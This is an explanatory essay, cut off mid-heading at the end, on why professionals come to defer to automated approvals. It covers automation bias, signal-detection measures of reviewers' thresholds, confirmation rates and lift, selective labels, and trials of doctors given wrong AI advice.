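# Professional judgement and automated approvals: why experts come to defer to models, and how institutions can protect dissent

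## What happens when an expert doubts a case that a model has approved?

An automated approval is a model's output that clears a case, or recommends clearing it, so that the case goes ahead unless a person objects. Banks, hospitals and audit firms have professionals review these outputs, and lawmakers rely on such review too. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require people to oversee high-risk systems once its duties for those systems take effect. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields now treat human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but they warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it. How much a reviewer adds depends on what she does when she disagrees with the model and how her employer responds.

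For example, a bank might use a model to score every account for signs of money laundering. The model clears nearly all of them, and an analyst reviews a batch of the cleared accounts. One belongs to a small furniture importer that receives round sums from companies with no visible connection to furniture. The analyst thinks there is perhaps a one in four chance that something is wrong.

An analyst who doubts the model's approval may say nothing. The account then stays open, and the file shows that the model cleared it and a human reviewed it without objecting, but not that she had doubts. In the United States, even a bank's formal decision can go unrecorded. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes unit, confirmed that a bank need not document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report, the form banks use to tell the government about possible crimes. An analyst's passing doubt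 comes well before that stage and is even less likely to be recorded.

Or she can raise a flag, which is a recorded doubt about a case with a request to hold or investigate it. The file now contains her name, the date and her reason. Her supervisor may read the flag, decide that the model is probably right and release the account. The file then closes with a flag, and nobody has learned whether the importer launders money. If the supervisor opens an inquiry instead, investigators ask for invoices and trace the companies. Any problem they establish is called a finding. If they establish none, the file again closes with a flag and no finding.

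An unconfirmed flag is one that has produced no finding. The account may have been sound, the investigation may have missed the laundering, or nobody may have investigated. A spreadsheet of analysts' results records all three the same way, and where problems are rare, even a good analyst will accumulate many unconfirmed flags.

An override is a decision that goes against the model's recommendation, so unlike a flag, it requires authority as well as doubt. A radiologist who rewrites an AI tool's draft diagnosis overrides the tool. The bank analyst can only ask her supervisor to freeze the account, and the override happens if the supervisor does so.

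The model has cleared the importer, so the model is right if the account is sound and wrong if it is bad. The analyst can be right or wrong too:

| | Account is sound (model right) | Account is bad (model wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Analyst right** | She sees no problem, and there is none | She doubts the account, with good reason |
| **Analyst wrong** | She doubts a sound account | She sees no problem, and both miss it |

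The bank employs her to catch the cases in the top right cell. But on the day of the review nobody knows which column the account belongs in, so her supervisor can't tell a justified doubt from a needless one. The table also describes what she thinks, which may differ from what she files. An analyst who correctly suspects a bad account but keeps quiet leaves the same record as one who suspects nothing.

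Researchers can measure how often a model changes an expert's mind by collecting the expert's judgement before she sees the model's. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, after a two-week gap, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They found that wrong AI advice overturned correct first judgements at a rate of about 7%. A bank that shows its analysts the model's verdict from the start cannot calculate such a rate, because it has no first judgements to compare with.

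### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of output, instead of checking for oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the concept in the 1990s, in work on cockpit automation. They distinguished commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction or recommendation without checking it or despite evidence against it, from omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it.

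*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, keeping a target centred with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Because the participants were undergraduates using a simplified cockpit, the size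 of the effect may not carry over to professionals.

With an automated approval, the two errors are hard to tell apart because "cleared" is both a recommendation and the absence of an alarm. If the account is bad and the analyst sees the odd transfers but releases it because the model cleared it, she makes an error of commission. If she never opens the list of transfers because no alert prompted her to, she makes an error of omission. The importer's file would look the same in either case.

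People also err in the opposite direction, by preferring a human forecaster to a better algorithm, a habit that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In several of their studies, participants forecast how well real business students had done on their course, then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's would determine a cash bonus. Some had first seen the model make forecasts and learned how each one turned out. The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study, yet people who had watched it were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and his co-authors explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake.

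Seeing an algorithm err can make people distrust it, but this does not show that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, report a general preference for algorithmic over human judgement. They complain that others have cited an influential paper on the effect of seeing errors as though it measured how often people use algorithms at all. An analyst may therefore defer to a model for months, then start to doubt all its decisions after it clears a notorious fraudster. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) warns that measures against automation bias may also teach overseers to discount AI outputs too heavily.

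### Sensitivity and threshold

An expert may agree with a model because she judges cases poorly or because she is reluctant to speak, and counting how often she agrees cannot separate the two. Signal detection theory does so by distinguishing sensitivity, the ability to tell bad cases from good ones, from the threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she speaks. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who oversee AI.

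Let *H* be the share of bad accounts that an analyst flags (her hits) and *F* the share of sound accounts that she flags (her false alarms). *Z* converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. The usual measures are then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where *d'* is sensitivity and *c* is the threshold. Suppose one analyst flags 80% of bad accounts and 20% of sound ones. Her *d'* is 1.68 and her *c* is 0. A colleague flags only 50% of bad accounts, but just 4.6% of sound ones. His *d'* is also 1.68, and his *c* is 0.84. He is exactly as good as she is at telling accounts apart. He misses more laundering because he waits until he is surer, and he sends investigators after far fewer innocent customers. Training him to read accounts better would be a strange response to his missed cases.

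The threshold *c* is measured on a scale of evidence, but a probability is often more natural. An expert's flagging threshold is the probability of a problem above which she raises a flag. The analyst who thinks there is a 25% chance of a problem with the importer will flag it if her threshold is 20% and stay silent if it is 50%.

A model's recommendation can change how much evidence people need before they say yes (their threshold) without changing how well they distinguish true cases from false ones (their sensitivity). Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people look at sets of 16 words and judge whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence with no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between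 the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present (the threshold, *c*, fell by 0.19 to 0.34, depending on the design). People who only explored the evidence had thresholds close to those of people working alone. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different from other participants'.

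Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, but their experiment used word puzzles, and their "experts" were members of the public who were good at them. This is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. The experiment also measured readiness to say that something is there, whereas an analyst reviewing an approval must say that something is wrong. The method does carry over, as does the warning that an organisation which tracks only accuracy can miss a shift in its reviewers' standards of evidence.

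### Belief, private doubt and not noticing

Suppose that after a year of working with the model, the analyst no longer flags accounts like the importer's. Her decisions now match the model's, and this could have happened in at least three ways.

She may believe the model. She looks at the transfers, thinks "one in four", sees that the model cleared the account and revises her estimate to one in twenty. This is reasonable if the model is accurate enough to justify the change. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats taking advice as a separate signal detection problem, in which the person must tell correct advice from incorrect. A general tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can worsen them when the person is more accurate. Believing the model does harm when she trusts it more than its record on similar cases justifies. In Skitka's experiment,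 the students who most believed that following the aid made them accurate also made more errors of both kinds. The remedy is to tell her how often the model is wrong about small importers and how past cases turned out. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see.

She may instead keep her doubt private. Her estimate is still one in four, but she has learned to speak only when she is nearly certain. To get her to speak up, her employer would have to change what happens to people who flag accounts. Statistics on the model's accuracy would not help, since her opinion of the account has not changed. Gaube and colleagues say effective oversight requires willingness to act, which they separate from the ability to detect a problem, and they list harm to reputation among the factors that affect how feasible it is to intervene. They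 also point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs. Their framework is a list of conditions that came out of a cross-disciplinary seminar, so it gives good reason to look for private doubt but does not estimate how common it is.

Or she may no longer notice the transfers, because they are on a page she has stopped opening, and so she forms no estimate. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on this kind of inattention and found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it. It does not require an inflated opinion of the machine either. Skitka's students underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, but they still missed events that it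 left out.

Protecting dissenters doesn't help an analyst who has no doubts to express, and warning her about errors may not help much either. In a second experiment, with 144 students working alone or in pairs, Skitka explained commission and omission errors to one group in advance. That group obeyed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either error, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. A person who knows about commission errors can stop and weigh an instruction when she sees it, but nothing prompts her to look for an event that the system hasn't announced. Omissions are more likely to be reduced by changing the work itself, such as what the screen displays, how many other tasks she has to do at the same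 time, and whether she examines the evidence before she sees the verdict.

Several of these processes can occur in the same task. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an annotation experiment with 2,784 people. Participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when they had more favourable attitudes towards AI, which seems to reflect belief in the suggestions. They also corrected fewer when a correction took extra effort, which could happen even if they doubted the suggestions.

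A bank that only counts flags cannot tell which process caused a decline. To find out, it would need to ask the analyst, in confidence, how likely she thinks a problem is, both before and after she sees the model's verdict. If her estimate drops, that suggests she has come to believe the verdict. If it stays high but she doesn't flag the case, that suggests she privately doubts the verdict. If her estimate is low from the start and the system's log shows that she never opened the list of transfers, she did not notice the problem.

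## Why do most well-founded flags never become findings?

A flag is well founded if the evidence available when the analyst raised it made a problem likely enough to justify an inquiry. That likelihood can be far below 50%. The bank's analyst gave the furniture importer a one in four chance of laundering money. If her estimates are accurate and she flags a hundred accounts like it, about 75 will be legitimate. Most of her doubts will be weaker than her doubt about the importer.

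Suppose the model has cleared 10,000 accounts and 20 of them are bad, a base rate of 0.2%. The analyst reviews every account and flags 60% of the bad ones and 2% of the sound ones. Her sensitivity, *d'*, is about 2.3, against 1.68 for the two analysts compared earlier.

| | Bad accounts | Sound accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 12 | about 200 | about 212 |
| **Not flagged** | 8 | about 9,780 | about 9,788 |
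| **Total** | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Her confirmation rate, the share of her flags that turn into findings, is 12 out of 212, or 5.7%, assuming investigators look into every flag and miss nothing. The rate is low because there are 499 sound accounts for every bad one, so her false flags outnumber her correct ones even though she wrongly flags only a small share of sound accounts.

Now suppose 20 of her flags in a row have come to nothing. If each flag has a 5.7% chance of success, the probability of such a run is

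$$(1 - 0.057)^{20} \approx 0.31$$

If an analyst flagged accounts by rolling dice, each flag would have only a 0.2% chance of success, and the probability of 20 failures in a row would be 0.998²⁰, or about 96%. Such a run is therefore about three times as likely from a dice-roller as from the skilled analyst. A supervisor who was 90% sure that the analyst was skilled, and thought the only alternative was that she was rolling dice, should still be 74% sure after the run.

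A finding is far stronger evidence about an analyst's skill than an unconfirmed flag is. A finding is 28 times as likely to come from the skilled analyst's flag as from the dice-roller's, while an unconfirmed flag is only about 6% more likely to come from the dice-roller. One finding therefore outweighs roughly 59 unconfirmed flags, and a supervisor who gives each the same weight will badly underrate the skilled analyst.

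The confirmation rate also leaves out the stakes. Say a needless inquiry costs the bank 1 and approving a bad account costs it 99. Inquiring into every flag wastes about 200 and avoids a loss of 12 × 99, or about 1,190. The bank comes out nearly 1,000 ahead even though 94% of the flags were wrong. More generally, if *p* is the probability that an account is bad, an inquiry is worth making when

$$99p > 1 - p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 1\%$$

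At these costs, she should flag any account that she thinks has at least a 1% chance of a problem, and 99 in 100 of her weakest flags should prove groundless. Investigating all 10,000 accounts would cost 9,980 and save only 1,980. Her inquiries save more than they cost because she chose which accounts to investigate.

Her flags are worth following up only if missing a bad account is at least about 17 times as bad as a needless inquiry. A bank that counts the harm to innocent customers whose accounts are frozen could put the ratio below 17.

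### Base rates and lift

Lift is the confirmation rate divided by the base rate. The analyst's is 5.7% divided by 0.2%, or about 28, which means that an account she flags is 28 times as likely to be bad as one drawn at random from the same pile. Lift is the fairer measure because the confirmation rate depends so heavily on which pile she happens to be given. Here is the same analyst, with the same skill, on three piles of 10,000:

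| Base rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Confirmation rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 | 200 | 5.7% | 28 |
| 2% | 120 | 196 | 38% | 19 |
| 20% | 1,200 | 160 | 88% | 4.4 |

A manager who saw only the confirmation rates would take these for three different people. The comparison also works against her over time. If a new version of the model halves the number of bad accounts it clears, her confirmation rate drops to 2.9%, although she is as good as before and her lift is still about 29. (This assumes the remaining bad accounts are no harder to spot, which is probably generous to her.)

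Lift is an imperfect correction. It can't exceed one divided by the base rate, so it shrinks when problems are common, as the bottom row shows. The ratio of her hit rate to her false alarm rate is 30 in every row. Lift comes close to that ratio only when problems are rare, as they usually are in automated approvals.

An analyst can also score well on both lift and the confirmation rate by flagging very few accounts. If she flags only the two most blatant launderers, her confirmation rate is 100% and her lift is 500, but she has missed 18 bad accounts.

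Auditors of the Dutch breast cancer screening programme guard against this by reading the confirmation rate together with two other numbers. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance and provide recommendations* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) describes their charts, each of which plots a group of radiologists by its recall rate (the share of women it recalls for further tests) and its confirmation rate (the share of those recalls that reveal cancer). Lines on the chart mark how many cancers the group finds per 1,000 women screened. One group reached a confirmation rate of 54.3% in 2015 among women who had been screened before, the highest in the ten years studied. In 2017 the auditors advised it to recall more women, because its recall rate was so low that a small increase might reveal more cancers. Its recall rate rose and it found more cancers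 in 2019, although the study could not establish that the advice caused this.

A confirmation rate probably also depends on whether the reviewer has earlier records to compare, and lift doesn't adjust for that. In the Dutch figures for 2019, the median group had a confirmation rate of 15% for women at their first screening and 37% for women at later ones. Cancer was no rarer at first screenings (the groups found slightly more of it there), but at later screenings radiologists can compare the new images with old ones, which probably explains much of the difference. An analyst who reviews new customers has no old transactions to compare, so she too will raise more false alarms than a colleague with ten years of account history.

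### When the inquiry misses the problem

Suppose now that investigators miss half of the real problems, rather than finding all of them as assumed so far. For example, they might close a file because the importer sent convincing forged invoices. The analyst's 12 correct flags then produce six findings, and her confirmation rate halves to 2.8%. The chance that 20 of her flags in a row produce no findings rises from 31% to 56%.

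Her judgement hasn't changed, but the records now group six of her correct flags with the 200 wrong ones. Lift is unaffected only if the bank estimates the base rate with inquiries that are equally likely to miss things. The inquiries are still worth making at the costs above, since six findings avoid a loss of 594.

Some flags get an answer that never reaches the person who raised them. When a bank turns an analyst's doubt into a suspicious activity report, any follow-up falls to law enforcement. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has reported that financial institutions wanted more feedback on how useful their reports were.

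### Selective labels

Flags against an automated approval can fail even more often than in the worked example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on German radiologists who could choose to use an AI that tags some scans as normal. Two radiologists read each scan. The AI tagged 154,891 scans as normal among women for whom at least one of the two used it. Of these scans, 8,032 still went to a consensus conference because at least one reader was suspicious, though some of those readers were not using the AI and had not seen its tag. The radiologists then recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers.

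About one in 95 recalls of women whose scans the AI had tagged normal revealed a cancer, compared with one in seven for all recalls in the group. If a missed cancer is 99 times as bad as a needless recall, the ratio used in the bank example, the benefit of these recalls barely outweighed the harm. Eisemann and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged normal. Cancer detection would have been 16.7% higher than in ordinary screening instead of 17.6% higher, and recalls would have been 15% lower instead of 2.5% lower. These figures favour the AI, because disagreeing with it found few cancers and sent many healthy women for tests.

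These figures can't show how good the radiologists' doubts were. Doctors did further tests only on the women they recalled, so the 20 cancers include only those that somebody suspected. Nobody yet knows how many cancers the other 153,000 women had. Dividing the confirmation rate of the recalls (20 out of 1,905) by the apparent base rate (20 out of 154,891) gives a lift of 81, but the 20s cancel, so the answer would be the same if the doctors had found two cancers or two hundred. A meaningful lift requires a base rate that doesn't come from the flags themselves.

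Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are the true outcomes of cases, and they are selective when people learn a case's outcome only if they made a certain decision about it. In the paper's bail example, a court learns whether a defendant will skip a hearing only if the judge releases him.

Which doubts go untested depends on whether approval reveals who was right. With loans and bail, it does. If a loan officer objects to an application and her bank lends anyway, a default will prove her right. If the bank refuses the loan on her advice, she can never show that she prevented a loss. With money laundering, an inquiry can prove the analyst right, but releasing the account closes the case and leaves her doubt untested. Child-protection hotlines have the same problem. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision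 Support* (2021) describes a setting where staff learn whether a child was at risk only if someone investigates the call. The study also ran simulations in which models learned from such incomplete records. A model that imitated the human decisions was unaffected, but all the other methods became less accurate. A bank that retrains its model on its own closed files therefore risks teaching the model to repeat past misses.

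The missing outcomes also fall exactly where the expert and the model disagree. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains this with loan officers whose past decisions are used to judge an AI. If the officers approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record shows who was right. If they refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there is no record. Without further assumptions, the difference in average cost between the officers and the AI can only be placed within a range whose width is

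$$(1 + \ell) \times \Pr(\text{officer refuses and AI would approve})$$

where *ℓ* is the cost of refusing a good borrower relative to that of lending to a bad one. If officers refuse 5% of applicants whom the AI would have accepted, they may be preventing five bad loans per hundred applications or turning away five good customers, and the bank's data fit both stories equally well.

A randomised trial can answer the narrower question of whether the AI's advice helps the officers. D'Amour discusses a proof by Ben-Michael and colleagues that a trial can compare officers who use the AI with officers who don't, even though nobody sees how the refused loans would have turned out. Random assignment gives both groups about the same share of good borrowers, so the group that accepts more of them must be refusing fewer. However, the trial can't show exactly how the officers compare with the AI working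 alone.

Statisticians often fill in missing outcomes from similar cases whose outcomes are known. This is unreliable if the expert acted on something nobody recorded, such as a customer's evasive manner on the telephone, because two accounts may look the same in the data even though only one of them worried the expert. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only partial answers when decision makers see more than the algorithm does, and needs further assumptions for exact ones.

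### What a supervisor can learn about the machine

Missing outcomes also distort what people believe about the model. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) describes a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends for or against a biopsy. She doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. For each patient, she combines her own reading with the machine's, orders a biopsy if cancer seems likely enough, and adjusts her trust in the machine according to the result. If she orders no biopsy, she learns nothing, so her trust doesn't change.

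While a doctor's trust in the machine is low, she follows her own reading. She orders biopsies for patients she suspects are ill, including some the machine cleared, so she sometimes finds disease it missed. Once her trust is high enough, she orders a biopsy only when the machine recommends one, so she no longer discovers its misses and they cannot reduce her trust.

De Véricourt and Gurkan measure trust as the log odds that the machine is the better judge. In the high-trust phase, the average change per patient is

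$$p\,H \log\frac{H_B}{H_W} + (1-p)\,F \log\frac{F_B}{F_W}$$

where *p* is the share of patients with cancer, *H* is the share of cancers the machine catches and *F* is the share of healthy patients for whom it wrongly recommends a biopsy. The subscripts *B* and *W* stand for a better and a worse machine, and *H* and *F* without subscripts belong to the machine she actually has. The first term is the trust she gains from confirmed cancers and the second, which is negative, is the trust she loses over false alarms. The machine's correct clearances appear nowhere, because she never checks them.

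When cancer is rare, false alarms outnumber confirmed cancers even if the machine is better than the doctor. The false alarms wear down her trust until she returns to her own judgement. She then checks a more balanced set of cases, her trust recovers, and the cycle repeats, so she never settles on the truth. When cancer is common, most biopsies recommended by even a machine worse than her find cancer. Her trust can then keep growing while patients whose cancers it misses go home undiagnosed, and she may end up permanently convinced that the machine is better than she is.

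Suppose the better machine catches 90% of cancers with a 5% false alarm rate, and the worse one catches 70% with a 15% rate. By the formula, cancer is rare enough to cause endless hesitation over the better machine when fewer than about 20% of patients have it, and common enough to risk lasting false confidence in the worse one when more than about 48% do.

At a base rate of 0.2%, the theory predicts wavering trust more than blind faith. ESMT Berlin, where both researchers work, concludes that people may keep overriding a good machine even if they have no built-in dislike of machines. Unlike the doctor, however, the bank's analyst has a pile containing only accounts that the model has cleared. If she trusts the model enough to let its clearances stand, she never asks for an inquiry and so never gets a result. By the same rule of learning, her trust would stop changing, whether or not the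 model deserved it.

The theory is based on mathematics, not observations of doctors, and depends heavily on the assumption that the doctor ignores every case she doesn't check. De Véricourt and Gurkan show that she would eventually learn the truth about the machine if she drew the right conclusions from how often its reading matches her own, or if she saw the outcome of every case. Random audits of cleared accounts would supply some of those outcomes. Suspicion is a poor substitute, because giving extra weight to the machine's errors makes a doctor less likely to become falsely confident in a bad machine, but giving them enough weight will make her abandon a good one permanently.

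### When a low confirmation rate does show poor judgement

A low confirmation rate is strong evidence against an analyst if investigators have examined many of her flags and seldom miss problems. The analyst in the worked example would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of having 200 flags investigated without a single finding, while the dice-roller would have about a two in three chance. Even if investigators missed half of all problems, the analyst's chance would be only 0.3%.

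The bank should then compare her rate with the base rate of 0.2% and the break-even point of 1%. If her rate is close to the base rate, she is choosing accounts no better than chance. If it is between the two, she has some skill, but the bank loses money by investigating everything she flags.

Such a loss may come from her threshold for flagging rather than her ability to tell bad accounts from sound ones. Suppose that ability stays the same, but she becomes anxious and starts flagging 20% of sound accounts. She would catch about 93% of the bad ones. She would also raise roughly 2,000 flags, of which 0.9% would be right, and the needless inquiries would cost more than the losses her flags prevented. The extra 1,800 flags would catch only about seven more launderers. Her employer should ask her to report fewer of her weakest suspicions.

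With poor discrimination, by contrast, extra flags bring no extra findings. In 2014 one Dutch group recalled 12.4% of women at their first screening, and 4.9% of those recalls revealed cancer. The group with the highest confirmation rate that year recalled 3.6% and found 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.1 for the first group. Differences between the women they screened may explain part of the gap, and Geertse and colleagues lacked complete data on cancers that surfaced between screenings. But a rarity of cancer cannot explain why the first group recalled so many women, and in 2015 the auditors strongly advised it to recall fewer.

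## Do experts follow a model when it is wrong?

Researchers have tested how far a model's errors mislead experts by giving them wrong advice, mostly in medicine, where the correct answer is easier to establish than in a money-laundering case. Experts usually do markedly worse with wrong advice than with right advice. It is much less clear how much of this effect is specific to advice from machines, or how much of it would occur in ordinary work.

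### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate a model's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. The other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The mean score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence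 interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Those averages cover all six cases, and both groups received sound recommendations in three of them. If the misled physicians did as well as the others on those three, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, a drop of 23 points. The errors lowered their scores a lot, but the physicians can't simply have copied the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the recommendations.

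Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor may also do worse after hearing a wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague, and that would not be automation bias. The trial cannot rule this out, since its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), lists only two groups, and both received their advice from ChatGPT.

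Let *A₊* and *A₋* be the mean scores with right and wrong advice from an AI, and *U* the mean score with no advice. The trial estimated the difference between *A₊* and *A₋*, which has two parts:

$$A_+ - A_- = (A_+ - U) + (U - A_-)$$

The first part is the help that right advice gives, and the second is the harm that wrong advice does. An unaided group would separate them. To isolate the machine's part, the researchers would also need groups that received identical advice from a human. If those groups score *H₊* and *H₋*, the effect specific to the machine is

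$$(A_+ - A_-) - (H_+ - H_-)$$

If doctors trust an AI's advice as much as they trust anyone else's, warning them only about machines would be too narrow. The AI's errors would still be harmful, and they could mislead more doctors than a colleague's errors, because everyone who uses the model can receive the same wrong advice.

### The same advice from a human

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) compared how physicians respond to advice attributed to an AI or to a human. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

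Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnoses or those of the other physicians. The accuracy of the advice did affect diagnoses. Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. In both groups, the estimated effect specific to AI was indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect.

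Gaube, Suresh and colleagues also classed 28% of the radiologists as susceptible, because they gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. Another 28% gave the right diagnosis both times. Two cases are too few to show that these are different types of doctor. The figures imply that radiologists misdiagnosed about half of the cases in which they received wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of error each time, luck alone would make 25% of them wrong twice and 25% right twice. The other physicians misdiagnosed about 62% of such cases. On the same assumption, luck would make 39% of them wrong twice, and the observed share was 42%. A bank that used similar evidence to identify which of its analysts were gullible would mostly be sorting them by luck.

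These results support Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but other studies have found that the source matters. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) calls the question unsettled and cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same error rate.

### Drifting towards a number

An expert can also go wrong without accepting the model's answer. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. They counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share that direct DNA sequencing requires. They recorded automation bias when an expert had been on the right side alone and moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments (7%). In another 29, the AI moved an expert from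 the wrong side to the right one. Estimates were still more accurate on average with AI, and the typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when the experts had no time limit.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. Among cases where the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, the share of experts who switched to the wrong answer must have been higher. But some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened without the AI. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, seldom give the same number, and no group repeated the task without the AI to measure this variation.

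Anchoring is the pull that a number exerts on the estimate of someone who has seen it. Researchers often model it as a weighted average,

$$F = (1 - w)\,I + w\,A$$

where *I* is the expert's own estimate, *A* is the AI's, *F* is the final answer and *w* is the weight on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.44 on the AI and 0.55 on the expert's own first estimate. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 20% of the cells are tumour cells and the AI's estimate is 40%. With *w* at 0.44 she answers about 29%. She has stayed closer to her own figure than to the AI's, but she has crossed the 25% line, so if her first estimate was on the right side, the count records automation bias.

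Whether the pathologist made a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. If two estimates are independent and equally accurate, it is sensible to average them, which gives each a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice a weight of only about 0.3, so the pathologists relied on the AI more than people usually rely on an adviser, but no more than would be sensible with an independent, equally accurate one. Their failure was in separating good estimates from poor ones, because they gave the AI's poor estimates less weight but could not disregard them.

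A high rate of reliance alone is therefore weak evidence of bias. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that research on clinical tools uses measures, such as trust and reliance, that often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians and when it isn't.

### When results contradict the model

Advice on a single case gives an expert little chance to discover that the adviser is unreliable. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians that chance. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned at once whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked for every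 patient in one experiment and for none in the other.

| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| **Recovery with the drug** | 70% | 70% |
| **Recovery without it** | 20% | 70% |
| **"High sensitivity" patients who got the drug** | 89% | 78% |
| **"Low sensitivity" patients who got the drug** | 56% | 37% |
| **Rated effectiveness, "high" patients (0–100)** | 69.5 | 67.6 |
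| **Rated effectiveness, "low" patients (0–100)** | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| **Correct rating for both** | 50 | 0 |

The classification had a large effect in both experiments, about 0.9 standard deviations on treatment and 0.7 on the ratings. Physicians also rated a useless drug almost as highly as one that more than tripled the chance of recovery. Deference to the AI does not fully explain this, because its labels only sorted the patients, although a "high sensitivity" label does imply that the drug helps someone. Vinas and colleagues attribute the similar ratings to an illusion of causality, in which physicians saw many treated patients recover and gave too little thought to how many would have recovered anyway.

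Continuing to believe the labels was a more forgivable mistake. In the first experiment, a typical physician treated about 27 "high" patients and 17 "low" ones. In samples of that size, the recovery rates of two identical groups will differ by ten percentage points or more about half the time, so a physician who began by trusting the AI could finish without seeing evidence that ruled out a moderate difference. Because of that trust, she also left only about three "high" patients untreated and could learn little about how such patients fared without the drug.

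The experiments also do not show that the labels persuaded physicians because they came from an AI, since no group received the same labels from a human. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the classification misled members of the public in the same way, even though it was not described as an AI's. In the first experiment with physicians, those who rated the AI as more reliable were not significantly more influenced by it.

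The set-up was artificial. The researchers recruited physicians through an online platform, relied on their word that they were doctors, and told them only each patient's label and outcome. Vinas and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to real decisions.

### Cadets and the public

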